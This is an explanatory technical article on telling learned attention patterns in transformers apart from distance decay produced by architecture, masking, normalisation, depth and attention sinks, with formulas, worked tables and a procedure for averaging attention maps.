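# Telling learned attention patterns from positional decay in transformers: averaged attention maps, their spread and their limits

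## Attention weights, positions and what would count as learned structure

Transformers, the neural networks that underlie today's large language models, process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Information passes from one token to another through attention. For each position in the text, the network computes weights over the available positions and takes a weighted average of the vectors stored there. Many units called attention heads do this in parallel, and a head "attends" to a position when it gives that position weight.

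Researchers often draw one head's attention weights on one text as a heat map, with a row for each position that receives information and a column for each position that supplies it. Many of these maps are brightest along the diagonal and fade away from it. A given head may have learned this pattern from the training text, since nearby words do tend to matter more in language. But the model's formula can also produce the same pattern before any training, and one heat map is not enough to distinguish the two causes.

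Distance curves have the same problem as heat maps. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) reports that average attention in the language models GPT-2, LLaMA and OPT falls steeply up to a distance of about 40 or 50 tokens and then levels off. The paper treats the fall as "degradation". At a distance of 80 tokens the weights lie between roughly 0.0011 and 0.0021, whereas equal sharing among 80 positions would give each 0.0125, so dilution alone does not explain the fall. The paper suggests that the remaining long-range weight collects at particular positions, such as an attention sink (a position, usually the first, that receives much attention whatever it contains). The comparison with equal sharing is useful, but it does not show whether training caused the fall or whether the fall would persist if the words changed.

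### How a head computes its weights

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer along with its form of attention. Write $x_i$ for the vector that represents the token at position $i$. A head multiplies this vector by three learned matrices and gets a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns scores into weights:

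$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(s_{il})} \quad \text{for } j \le i.$$

Here $i$ is the destination, the position that the head is updating, and $j$ is the source, the position that supplies information. The offset is the distance $i - j$, so a token's offset from itself is 0 and its offset from the previous token is 1. The head's output at the destination is $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) use the same "source" and "destination" terms in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They point out that the attention weights determine where information comes from, while separate matrices determine what information the head moves. An attention map shows only the weights, so it doesn't show what information the head moves.

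Each query and key vector has $d_k$ coordinates. If these are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$, so vectors with many coordinates would tend to produce large scores, and the softmax would put nearly all the weight in a row on one source. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ counteracts this. The softmax also makes the weights in each row sum to one, so one source can gain weight only if others lose it. The weights depend only on the differences between scores in a row, because adding the same number to all the scores leaves the weights unchanged.

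The causal mask restricts attention to positions $j \le i$. Before the softmax, the model sets every score for a later position to minus infinity, so those positions get zero weight and the attention map is lower triangular. Language models train by predicting the next token, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the mask, the model could use the token it is supposed to predict during training.

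A four-token text makes this concrete. Take "the cat sat down", and suppose that the score is 0 at offset 0 and drops by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, with each step back. Each weight is then half of the one to its right:

| Destination | Source 1: the | Source 2: cat | Source 3: sat | Source 4: down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: cat | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: sat | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0 |
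| 4: down | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

In the last row, the exponentials of the four scores are 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. They add up to 15/8, so the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15. On a heat map, these weights look like those of a head that favours recent words. The source of the 0.69 is still unspecified.

GPT-2 small, which much of this research uses, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 attention maps for a single sentence.

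### How position enters the scores

A dot product between two token vectors contains no information about word order, so designers have to add it. How they add it largely determines what we can infer from an attention map whose weights fall with distance.

The oldest method, absolute position embeddings, adds a position vector $p_i$ to the token's vector $x_i$ before the first layer, so a first-layer query becomes $W_Q(x_i + p_i)$. Vaswani and colleagues computed the position vectors from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, and got nearly identical results with learned vectors. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learn a separate vector for each position up to a maximum length. Learned position vectors have no built-in preference for near tokens over far ones. With sine and cosine vectors, a head can still pick out a fixed offset because, as Elhage and colleagues note, moving a set number of positions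 along the text rotates the position vector, and the query and key matrices can supply the matching rotation.

Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, dropped the position vectors and subtracted a penalty from the score instead. Their method, ALiBi ("attention with linear biases"), uses

$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j - m\,(i - j),$$

leaving out the scaling factor, where the slope $m$ differs between heads and stays fixed throughout training. With eight heads the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256; with sixteen, the steepest is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. Give that steepest head four tokens whose dot products are all equal and it reproduces the table above to within 0.01, with no learning at all. Press and colleagues did try trainable slopes, and gave them up because the models then coped poorly with texts longer than those in training. The earlier T5 model also adds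 a distance-dependent number to each score, but there training sets the numbers. So "the model has a distance bias" is not yet an answer to whether anyone put it there by hand.

Most large language models now use rotary position embedding (RoPE); *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) lists the LLaMA, PaLM and DeepSeek families among them. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, split each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotated every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The pairs rotate at different speeds, from one radian per token down to about one ten-thousandth of a radian. In the dot product of a query and a key, the shared rotation cancels, so position affects the score only through the offset between the two tokens. Su and colleagues derived an upper bound on the score that shrinks with distance, and presented this decay as an advantage of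 the method. RoPE allows this decay but does not force it. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, found the decay when every query and key was the same constant vector, but not when they drew the vectors at random from a Gaussian distribution, where the expected score is zero at every offset. They also proved that for any query and any chosen distance, there is a key that makes attention peak at that distance.

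The causal mask also brings in position, even in a model with no position encoding. The first token has one source available and the hundredth has a hundred, so a head that treats all its sources alike gives each a weight of $1/i$ at position $i$. In the table, the diagonal shrinks from 1.00 to 0.53 although every diagonal score is 0, purely because later rows divide the weight among more sources. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the mask also makes influence drift towards the first token as depth grows in a simplified attention-only network, whatever the text. However, Barbero and colleagues proved that a head with no position encoding cannot reliably attend to the previous token. In their counterexample, the text is one token repeated, so all the keys are the same and the softmax has to share the weight equally.

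### Learned is one question, content-dependent is another

When people ask whether an attention pattern is "real", they often mean both whether training produced it and whether it changes when the tokens change but the positions stay the same. Neither property implies the other. A pattern can depend on content without being learned, since random query and key matrices already give different scores to different tokens.

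Decay built into the architecture is the clearest case of a pattern that training did not produce. An ALiBi penalty is present throughout training. The dot products can work against it, but average attention that fades with distance should be expected from such a model.

Attention to the previous token is usually learned, but it may not depend on what the tokens are. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) counts a head as positional if its largest weight falls on one particular relative position at least 90% of the time. In the translation models it examined, that position was always the token just before or just after. Heads could attend to the next token because they were in an encoder, which has no causal mask. These positional heads were largely the ones that mattered most to the model. The 90% rule is practical but narrow. It would miss a head that spreads its weight evenly over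 all earlier tokens, even though that head's weights don't depend on content either.

Barbero and colleagues traced how Gemma 7B, an open Google model that uses RoPE, attends to the previous token. In an idealised version, every key is the same vector, and every query is that vector rotated by one position. After RoPE applies its own rotations, the query lines up exactly with the key one step back. The fastest-rotating pairs of coordinates misalign all the other keys within a token or two, and Gemma's previous-token head relies on those pairs. This mechanism depends on word order being available. Consistent with that, *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) reports that a model trained without position information spread its strongest attention more uniformly over offsets than one trained with it.

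The same pattern can also be set by hand. *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (2020) calls previous-token and next-token attention "trivial positional patterns" and replaces seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer with hand-written ones. The attention map of a hand-written previous-token head could be indistinguishable from that of a learned one.

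A model can also learn smooth decay. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) describes a transformer with a trainable bias for each distance. In the first layers, the learned bias declined roughly linearly with distance, much like ALiBi's. In the upper layers, it was positive for immediate neighbours, fell below zero within the first ten tokens, and rose back to about zero by a distance of 100. The shape of a curve is therefore poor evidence of its origin, since training can produce a linear decline similar to the one ALiBi's designers built in.

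Content-dependent patterns follow the tokens. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, show GPT-2 heads that pick out items in a list or words in a repeated phrase, wherever they occur. A content-dependent head can also produce a map that looks positional. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes a first-layer GPT-2 head that attends mostly to its own position, which appears on a map as a bright diagonal. The position terms in the head's weights do not predict this diagonal. It appears because the head gives high scores to identical tokens, and every token is identical to itself. A last-layer head in Gemma 7B also has a bright diagonal, but rotary position encoding causes it. An earlier copy of the same token should therefore draw attention away from the diagonal in the GPT-2 head but not in the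 Gemma head.

We should probably expect attention to depend on both position and content by default. For example, one Gemma head attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports that attention depends strongly on distance in models trained on artificial grammars. After subtracting the average weight at each distance, the paper finds that the remaining attention concentrates on tokens at the ends of grammatical units, a pattern the averages alone would not have shown.

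*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) approximates attention in GPT-2 small's first layer as a positional kernel (the attention a head would give each position if the tokens made no difference) multiplied by a content factor. Some kernels are local, some are nearly uniform, and some decay slowly. The slowly decaying heads show little visible structure on an attention map, and their weights depend only weakly on content. Together they still provide a running summary of the surrounding text, which one neuron uses to distinguish British from American spelling.

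### Which comparison answers which question

A test of whether training produced a pattern needs an untrained baseline, which can be a copy of the same architecture with random weights or a calculation from the mask and any fixed bias. If attention fades in the same way in the baseline, the fading is not evidence of learning. This comparison is needed because even a random network can have structure. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, 2026) shows that untrained transformers already give some tokens probabilities orders of magnitude higher than the rest, and that traces of these preferences last through training, clearly enough to tell apart two models that differ only in their random starting weights. This result concerns next-token predictions, not attention maps, but it suggests using the trained model's own starting weights as the baseline where they are available, because some of what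 looks learned may have come from those weights.

Comparing a head with the untrained copy does not show whether its attention weights depend on content. Testing that requires comparing different inputs at the same positions. If we replace "the cat sat down" with four other tokens and the bottom row of the table is still 0.07, 0.13, 0.27, 0.53, and this holds over many texts, the head is following position. If the weights change, they depend at least partly on the tokens. This test cannot show that anything was learned, because an ALiBi head with equal dot products and Gemma's previous-token head would both pass as purely positional.

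In Vig and Belinkov's study of GPT-2 small, the second comparison changes the interpretation of one head. Excluding attention to the first token, 42% of the attention in head 11 of layer 4 connects words in a direct grammatical relation, the highest share of any head. That figure alone could suggest that the head parses sentences. However, its weights barely change from one sentence to the next, less than those of any other head in the model. It attends to the previous token, and in their corpus a token has a 42% chance of being grammatically related to the one before it.

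## Decay that appears without any learning

The simplest untrained baseline needs only arithmetic, and it already produces attention that fades with distance.

### How equal attention turns into a falling curve

A head that scores all its permitted positions equally produces the uniform causal baseline:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{i} \quad \text{for } j \le i.$$

Within a row, the neighbouring token and the first token of the text get exactly the same weight, so the head gives no extra weight to near tokens. Untrained models come close to this on average, because random query and key matrices produce positive and negative scores about equally often at every position. The weight averaged over many random draws is therefore about $1/i$, though the weights in any one head vary around that value.

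Researchers often reduce a map to a curve by offset: they take all pairs of positions that lie $d$ tokens apart and average their weights. In a text of $n$ tokens, only the destinations from $d+1$ onwards have a source $d$ tokens back. There are $n-d$ of them, and the baseline gives them weights $1/(d+1)$ down to $1/n$. The mean is therefore

$$\bar A(d) = \frac{1}{n-d}\sum_{i=d+1}^{n}\frac{1}{i} = \frac{H_n - H_d}{n-d},$$

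where $H_n = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$ is the $n$-th harmonic number and $H_0 = 0$. For eight tokens this gives:

| Offset | Destinations in the average | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 8 | 0.340 |
| 1 | 2 to 8 | 0.245 |
| 2 | 3 to 8 | 0.203 |
| 4 | 5 to 8 | 0.159 |
| 7 | 8 only | 0.125 |

The curve drops steeply and then flattens only because each offset averages over a different set of rows, though the shape resembles a preference for recent tokens. The average at offset 0 includes the first row, where one token holds all the weight, and the second, where two tokens share it, while the average at offset 7 includes only the last row, where eight tokens share it.

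This effect can lower the mean by at most a factor of $H_n$, from $H_n/n$ at offset 0 to $1/n$ at the largest offset. That factor is 2.7 for eight tokens and about 7.5 for 1,024, so a measured curve that falls by a factor of 100 over 1,024 tokens needs another explanation. The effect disappears if we look at one row at a time. It also disappears if we multiply each weight by $i$ before averaging, because an indifferent head then gets a value of 1 at every offset.

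The weight on a single source also decays as the text goes on. A source at position $j$ gets a weight of $1/(j+d)$ from the destination $d$ tokens later. On logarithmic axes, the slope of this weight against $d$ is $-d/(j+d)$, which starts near 0 and approaches $-1$. Over a limited range, the curve is easy to mistake for a power law, which has the form $a\,d^{-b}$.

Kenealy and Mozer (2025) made this kind of comparison on Gemma 3. A power law described the decline of attention, but a baseline with no free parameters fitted better at every key position. They also report an R² (the share of variance that a fit accounts for) of 0.269 on the logarithms of the weights for both the trained model and an untrained one. The matching figures suggest, but do not establish, that the decay does not depend on training.

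The first result is decent evidence for that. A baseline with no adjustable parameters can't be fitted to the data, so it should do worse than a fitted curve unless its shape is about right. The matching R² values are much weaker evidence. If we compute R² against the uniform causal baseline, which predicts the same value for every weight in a row, shuffling the weights within each row doesn't change R². A head that puts 90% of each row on the previous token would therefore get the same R² as one that puts 90% on the first token, provided both spread the rest evenly, even though their patterns are clearly different.

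An R² of 0.269 also leaves 73% of the variance unexplained. In an untrained model, we'd expect random scores to produce that remainder. Over a long map, the logarithm of $1/i$ has a variance of about 1/4, regardless of the map's length. If the random scores have a variance of 1, which is the aim of dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the baseline should account for about 0.25 out of 1.25, or a fifth. In the trained model, a remainder of the same size could contain previous-token heads, attention between matching words, or other effects of training. Distinguishing these learned patterns from random scores would require comparing the two models' remainders, for instance by checking whether they keep the same sign at the same positions across texts.

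### Penalties, rotations and normalisation

Equal scores are the right baseline only for a model whose architecture adds nothing to them. With all dot products equal, ALiBi's penalty of $m$ per token gives the baseline

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{-m(i-j)}}{\sum_{l=0}^{i-1} e^{-ml}}.$$

The weight halves every $0.69/m$ tokens, which is 1.4 tokens for a slope $m$ of 1/2 and 177 tokens for a slope of 1/256. Wu and colleagues proved that if the query and key matrices are bounded, the weight at distance $d$ lies between two constant multiples of $e^{-md}$, whatever the text. But the constants can be very far apart, so a trained head can still override the penalty over modest distances.

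Averaging over heads changes the shape of the decay again. For eight ALiBi heads with the standard slopes from 1/2 to 1/256 and equal dot products, at a destination far into a long text, the mean weight is about 0.038 at distance 4, 0.010 at distance 16 and 0.0023 at distance 64. Each fourfold increase in distance divides the weight by roughly four, which is close to a power law, even though every head decays exponentially. A power law in a layer's average therefore need not describe any head in that layer, or anything about language.

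Researchers seem to disagree about whether RoPE has any built-in decay. Wu and colleagues derive one by assuming that only the slowest-rotating pair of coordinates matters, that the query and key point in nearly the same direction before rotation, and that the text is short enough that the rotation never exceeds half a turn. The weight then falls roughly as $e^{-c(i-j)^2\theta^2}$, where $\theta$ is the rotation per token and $c$ is a positive constant. With the usual $\theta$ of about 1/10,000, the exponent at a distance of 1,000 tokens is only $-c/100$, so this decay is much milder than ALiBi's.

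Barbero and colleagues, whose random queries and keys showed no decay on average, object to the second assumption. If a query and key start out aligned, rotating one of them can only reduce the match, but if they start out misaligned, the rotation can bring them closer together, so that the score rises with distance. The two results are compatible because they describe different queries and keys. The random case applies to an untrained model. Rotating a vector drawn from a symmetric Gaussian distribution leaves its distribution unchanged, so the scores have the same distribution at every offset, not just the same mean. Training can change this if a head learns a mean query and a mean key that align better at some distances than at others.

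Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) is a less obvious source of decay because its formula does not include position. It rescales each token's vector to a standard size before attention. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* that it makes second-layer attention scores favour recent tokens in a simplified model with no learned parameters and no position encoding.

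In the first layer, each token attends mostly to itself and a little to every token before it. The new vector at position $i$ is therefore a large multiple $c$ of the token's own vector plus one copy of each earlier token's vector, all divided by $c + i - 1$. A later source $j$ shares more earlier tokens with the destination $i$, so the overlap between their sums grows in proportion to $c + j - 1$. Without normalisation, the source's divisor is also $c + j - 1$, so the two cancel and all earlier sources get the same score. LayerNorm in effect replaces that divisor with the length of the undivided sum, which grows more slowly, so later sources score higher.

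The bias toward nearer tokens is tiny when the token vectors are random and independent. Kim and colleagues ran ten million simulations with ten tokens each and counted how often the nearer of two earlier source tokens had the higher score, so 0.5 means no bias. The figure was 0.5015 for vectors with 16 coordinates and 0.5000 for vectors with 64. When all the vectors shared a common component, it rose to 0.638 and 0.554 respectively. Adding residual connections, which carry each token's old vector forward alongside the update, lowered it to 0.593 and 0.546. The common component imitates pretrained models, whose token vectors tend to point in similar directions, so the larger bias relies on a property of trained models. The bias also depends on both positions, not only on the distance between them, so no single curve by offset can describe it.

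### What stacking layers does to distance

Everything so far concerns attention weights within one layer. A model's prediction depends on many layers, and across them the effect of distance can reverse.

Take two layers of uniform causal attention and ignore everything else in the network. The first-layer vectors reach the last token through every intermediate position $k$, so the total influence of source $j$ on the last of $n$ tokens is

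$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=j}^{n}\frac{1}{k} = \frac{H_n - H_{j-1}}{n}.$$

With eight tokens, the first token has an influence of 0.340, the fourth 0.111 and the eighth only 0.016. These are the same harmonic numbers as before, but now the most distant token has the most influence, because the first token feeds into all eight intermediate averages and the last into only one.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked this out for any depth. If $x = j/n$ is a token's relative position in a long text, its influence after $H$ layers has the density

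$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}.$$

With one layer, all tokens have equal influence on the last token, and each further layer moves influence towards the start. Residual connections shift it back towards the end, because they let the last token keep part of its own vector. Chowdhury models a layer as $(1-\alpha)I + \alpha M$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, $M$ is the matrix of $1/i$ weights and $\alpha$ is the share that comes from attention. With two layers, eight tokens and $\alpha = 1/2$, influence is 0.147 for the first token, falls to 0.071 for the seventh and rises to 0.316 for the eighth. This lopsided U resembles the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models find information less reliably when it is in the middle of a long prompt.

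To test the formula, Chowdhury gave Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer open model, random weights, fed it 2,048 tokens, and measured the size of the gradient, meaning how strongly a small change to each input token's vector would alter the output at the last position. The measured profile had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the theoretical one. Switching RoPE off left the profile almost unchanged (the correlation was again 0.99), and untrained GPT-2 models, which use learned position vectors instead of RoPE, had the same U-shaped profile.

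A second experiment compared the random network with the pretrained one. The pretrained model's curve, averaged over 200 long question-answering texts, kept the U shape but added sharp local spikes. Chowdhury then joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators, so that the topic changed at tokens 300, 600 and so on in every text. The pretrained model had spikes at those boundaries, and the random one did not. So the spikes are learned responses to a change of content. They look positional in the averaged curve only because the experiment put every change of content at the same positions.

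This is good evidence that a U-shaped profile can exist before training. The further claim, that training merely fails to overcome it, is harder to accept. The ratio between the peak and the trough was about 100 in the random network and about 1,000 in the pretrained one, so training contributed to the valley. RoPE's irrelevance at the start also doesn't show that it stays irrelevant, since Gemma's previous-token head depends on RoPE's fastest rotations. Gradient influence also differs from attention weight. In the untrained network, the weights within each layer are close to $1/i$, with no special role for the first token, but influence still accumulates at that token.

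Wu and colleagues had already shown that the drift towards the first token doesn't require uniform weights. Softmax gives every permitted position a weight above zero, so at every layer each token puts at least some small weight $\varepsilon$ on each earlier position. The first token can attend only to itself. After $t$ layers, the influence of token $j$ is at most a constant times $(1-(j-1)\varepsilon)^t$, which goes to zero for every token except the first. Restricting attention to a sliding window of recent tokens slows the drift but does not prevent it.

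With ALiBi, the two tendencies compete. The total penalty on a route through several layers depends only on the overall distance, however the route divides it into steps, but there are more ways to divide a long distance than a short one. Influence at distance $x$ is then proportional, up to constant factors, to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx},$$

which peaks near $x = t/(e^m - 1)$. For a slope of 1/2 and $t = 12$, that is about 18 tokens back. Each layer taken alone favours the nearest token, and the stack as a whole does not.

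The same study trained small attention-only networks on a retrieval task in which the answer was equally likely to appear at any of eight positions. Deeper networks favoured early positions more strongly, with or without position encoding, and ALiBi's decay reduced that bias more than RoPE's did. Since the training data had no positional bias, the architecture probably caused it. However, the U shape appeared only when Wu and colleagues trained on data with answers at the first or last position. This fits poorly with a U shape that exists before training, unless residual connections explain the discrepancy.

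In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) examined how much difference residual connections make. They let the attention share, $\lambda_t$, vary by layer and proved that the outcome at infinite depth depends on the sum of these shares. If the sum is finite, later tokens keep some influence on themselves, but if it is infinite, all influence collapses onto the first token, as in a network without residual connections. Any fixed positive share gives an infinite sum, so Chowdhury's residual connections only delay the collapse. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the part of the last token's vector that bypasses attention falls to about 6 in 100 million after 24 layers.

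Real models have finite depth, so the size of the shares matters. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated the shares from the sizes of the vectors on the residual and attention paths in pretrained models. For models that use ALiBi, they then predicted the influence profile from only the mask, the fixed slopes and the measured shares, leaving out the content scores. They compared this prediction with gradient influence averaged over 1,000 texts, using the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average fraction of the text's length that influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the distance was 0.62 when residual connections were ignored, 0.60 with a fixed half-and-half split and 0.09 with the measured shares.

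For the ALiBi model Falcon-RW-7B, the distance was 0.03, so a calculation that takes no words as input reproduced the average influence profile of a trained language model almost exactly. The calculation still depends on learning, because the shares come from trained networks. Chowdhury had objected to an earlier version of the theory for this reason. The RoPE results depend on learning even more. Deleting the content scores there would also delete the rotations, so Herasimchyk and colleagues used averaged contributions from the trained heads, which include any positional patterns those heads had learned.

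### Attention sinks, a learned pattern that ignores content

Attention sinks also draw attention towards the start of the text, but they differ from the uniform $1/i$ baseline because they concentrate attention weight within a layer. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that sinks appear during pretraining, once optimisation has become effective and the model has seen enough data. Sinks are therefore learned, unlike the baseline, although they too mostly ignore content. Chowdhury instead treats the two as the same phenomenon, arguing that the geometry forces sinks into existence before training makes use of them.

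In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how the first position gets its role in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same fixed transformation to it in every text. This pushes its vector in a direction that an early feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) amplifies enormously. Normalisation then shrinks the vector back to ordinary size, leaving it almost the same whatever the token was. Its key is also almost constant, so a head can learn queries that match it every time. The researchers tested each vocabulary item in first position in seven models, and at least 98% of the items triggered the amplification.

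The amplification can produce a sink, but sinks can also form without it. A model that Sun and colleagues trained with a different normalisation had almost no amplification but stronger sinks. The pattern is also not purely positional. Full stops and line breaks can become sinks in the middle of a text, because they also attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

The usual explanation for attention sinks is that each row of attention weights has to sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add still has to put its weight somewhere. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves this for a task in which a model has to output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. The head can't erase the ordinary tokens' values, since it needs them at the trigger. To output zero elsewhere, it has to put nearly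 all its weight on a token whose value is empty, and the first token is the one available. Any single-layer softmax model that solves the task accurately enough must do this at every position except the trigger. If a simpler function without the sum-to-one rule replaces the softmax, the model can solve the task with no weight on the first token.

The task is artificial, but it resembles what Gemma's apostrophe head does. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* also reports no sinks in language models of up to a billion parameters trained with unnormalised sigmoid attention, as the theorem would suggest.

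Ran-Milo also plotted the mean and standard deviation of the learned attention weights over 1,000 examples, and the deviation was negligible. This doesn't show that the head ignores content, because the trigger was at position 8 in every example, which makes the head's response to a token look like a response to a position. Varying the trigger's position would have produced a visible spread.

Other explanations concern what the spare weight does. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks stop deep models from blending their tokens' vectors too thoroughly. Sun and colleagues interpret sinks as a makeshift gate that lets a head ignore distant text when only nearby words matter. To test this, they trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and measured the "sink ratio", an index of how common sinks are, which was 46% in the standard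 model. Adding an explicit gate that could turn down each head's output depending on the current text lowered the ratio to between 4% and 7% without worsening predictions. Computing the training loss only at positions from 1,024 onwards lowered it to 13%. These explanations are compatible, and the gating result supports all of them to some degree, since a head whose output can be turned down has less need for a sink to hold unused weight.

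A sink distorts a curve by offset in the opposite direction from the uniform baseline. Suppose that in our eight-token text every destination after the first puts 0.8 on the first token and divides the remaining 0.2 equally among the other permitted positions. The mean weight is then 0.16 at offset 1, 0.23 at offset 4 and 0.80 at offset 7. Attention appears to grow with distance because each offset includes exactly one pair whose source is the first token, and longer offsets have fewer other pairs to lower the mean. For this reason, researchers often exclude the first token from their measurements.

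The sink also lowers all the other weights. If it takes 85% of the attention in a row of 80 positions and the head spreads the rest evenly, the other 79 positions get about 0.0019 each. The average weight at a distance of 80 tokens in GPT-2, LLaMA and OPT, which looked low compared with an equal share, is about the same.

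## Computing and reading an averaged attention map

The untrained baselines predict average attention, so to compare a trained head with them, we average its attention maps over many texts. Averaging keeps patterns that recur at the same positions and blurs patterns whose positions depend on the words in each text.

### The procedure

For a model with a causal mask, the steps are:

1. Choose a corpus of texts of the kind the question is about.
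2. Cut the texts to one length $n$, and begin each with a start token if the model always saw one there in training.
3. Run the model on each text $m$ and record the weights $A^{(m)}_{ij}$ of every head.
4. For each head and each pair of positions, add the weight to a running sum and add one to a count $N_{ij}$.
5. Divide each sum by its count, and keep the counts with the result:

$$\bar A_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_{ij}}\sum_{m} A^{(m)}_{ij}.$$

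Keeping a running sum of the maps, rather than storing each one, matters in practice because one head's map of a 6,000-token text has about 18 million entries. If all the texts have $n$ tokens, each row of the averaged map still sums to one.

The procedure averages weights rather than scores, because adding a constant to a whole row of scores doesn't change the weights. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026), which studies models that match images with captions, plots the mean score that a caption's final token gives to each position in the caption, and finds higher values at early positions. But captions differ in length, so the averages at late positions come only from long captions. If the scores in long captions include a different constant, the end of the curve shifts without any change in attention.

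### Unequal lengths, start tokens and packed documents

Under a causal mask, padding after the end of a text can't affect earlier rows, so we can pad short texts on the right and leave the padded rows out of both the sum and the count. $N_{ij}$ is then the number of texts with at least $i$ tokens. Dividing by the size of the whole corpus instead would make the late rows too faint. For example, if 20 texts out of 100 reach token 500, row 500 would sum to 0.2 rather than 1.

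Even with the right count, late rows average over fewer texts, all of them long. Vig and Belinkov used Wikipedia sentences with an average of 27.7 tokens, but kept only the first ten tokens of each sentence when they needed an average for each pair of positions. For prompts of unequal length, *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) divides each prompt into bins and averages the share of attention that falls in each bin. This lines up the beginnings and ends of the prompts, but it hides any pattern narrower than a bin.

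Whether the input begins with a start token can matter more than its length. In their study of attention sinks, Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters. When they ran a model trained with a start token always in first position without that token, their measure of how common sinks are fell from 91% to 0.05%, and the prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. An averaged map made without the token would describe a model that no longer works. In a model trained without a fixed start token, the measure was 65% with or without the token.

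Reusing packed training windows causes a less obvious error. Training pipelines usually join documents end to end and cut the result into windows, so each window holds several documents. With only the causal mask, tokens can attend to the unrelated documents before their own, which *Breaking the Block* (2025) calls "attention contamination". Some pipelines, including the one in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), block this attention and restart the position count at each document boundary, so a token's position no longer matches its place in the window.

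Suppose that every document has four tokens, the boundaries fall at random places in the windows, and a head attends equally to every token it may attend to. A given row of the window is equally likely to hold the first, second, third or fourth token of a document, so its average weights at offsets 0 to 3 are 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. The weight falls by a factor of eight within the row even though the head doesn't favor nearby tokens. This decay disappears if we count positions from the start of each document or give each document its own window.

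Start tokens inside a window also move the sink. When *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the start token to position 16 in Llama-3.2-3B, a sink formed there from layer 1 on. If start tokens fall at different positions in different windows, averaging spreads the sink over many columns instead of showing one sharp column.

### Reducing the map to a curve or a number

Even an averaged map is too large to inspect for every head, so researchers reduce it further. The last column gives the value for a head that attends equally to all permitted positions, where $H_n$ is again the $n$-th harmonic number.

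| Summary | Formula | Indifferent head |
|---|---|---|
| Mean by offset $d$ | $\frac{1}{n-d}\sum_{i=d+1}^{n}\bar A_{i,i-d}$ | $\frac{H_n-H_d}{n-d}$ |
| Mean received by source $j$ | $\frac{1}{n-j+1}\sum_{i=j}^{n}\bar A_{ij}$ | $\frac{H_n-H_{j-1}}{n-j+1}$ |
| Profile of destination $i$ | $\bar A_{i1},\dots,\bar A_{ii}$ | $\frac{1}{i}$ throughout |
| Mean attention distance | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\le i}(i-j)\,\bar A_{ij}$ | $\frac{n-1}{4}$ |

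The first two formulas in the last column are the same when $j = d+1$. An indifferent head therefore produces the same falling curve in both plots, which looks like a preference for near tokens when we plot by offset and for early tokens when we plot by source.

The **mean by offset** doesn't record which row each weight came from. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "average slash score" and selects heads that reach 0.1 at some offset. A head could reach 0.1 by giving a tenth of its weight to the previous token in every row, or by giving all its weight to the previous token in a tenth of the rows, as a head that responds only to apostrophes might. *WavePrune* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires nearly every row to put nearly all its weight on the offset.

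Some studies add up the weight at each offset without dividing by the number of pairs. *BOSCH* (2026) does this to find how much of a head's attention falls inside a sliding window, which is an appropriate use of the total. However, the total exaggerates how much attention decays with distance. For a head that attends equally to the current token and all earlier ones in an eight-token sequence, the total falls by a factor of 22 from the nearest offset to the farthest, while the mean falls by a factor of 2.7.

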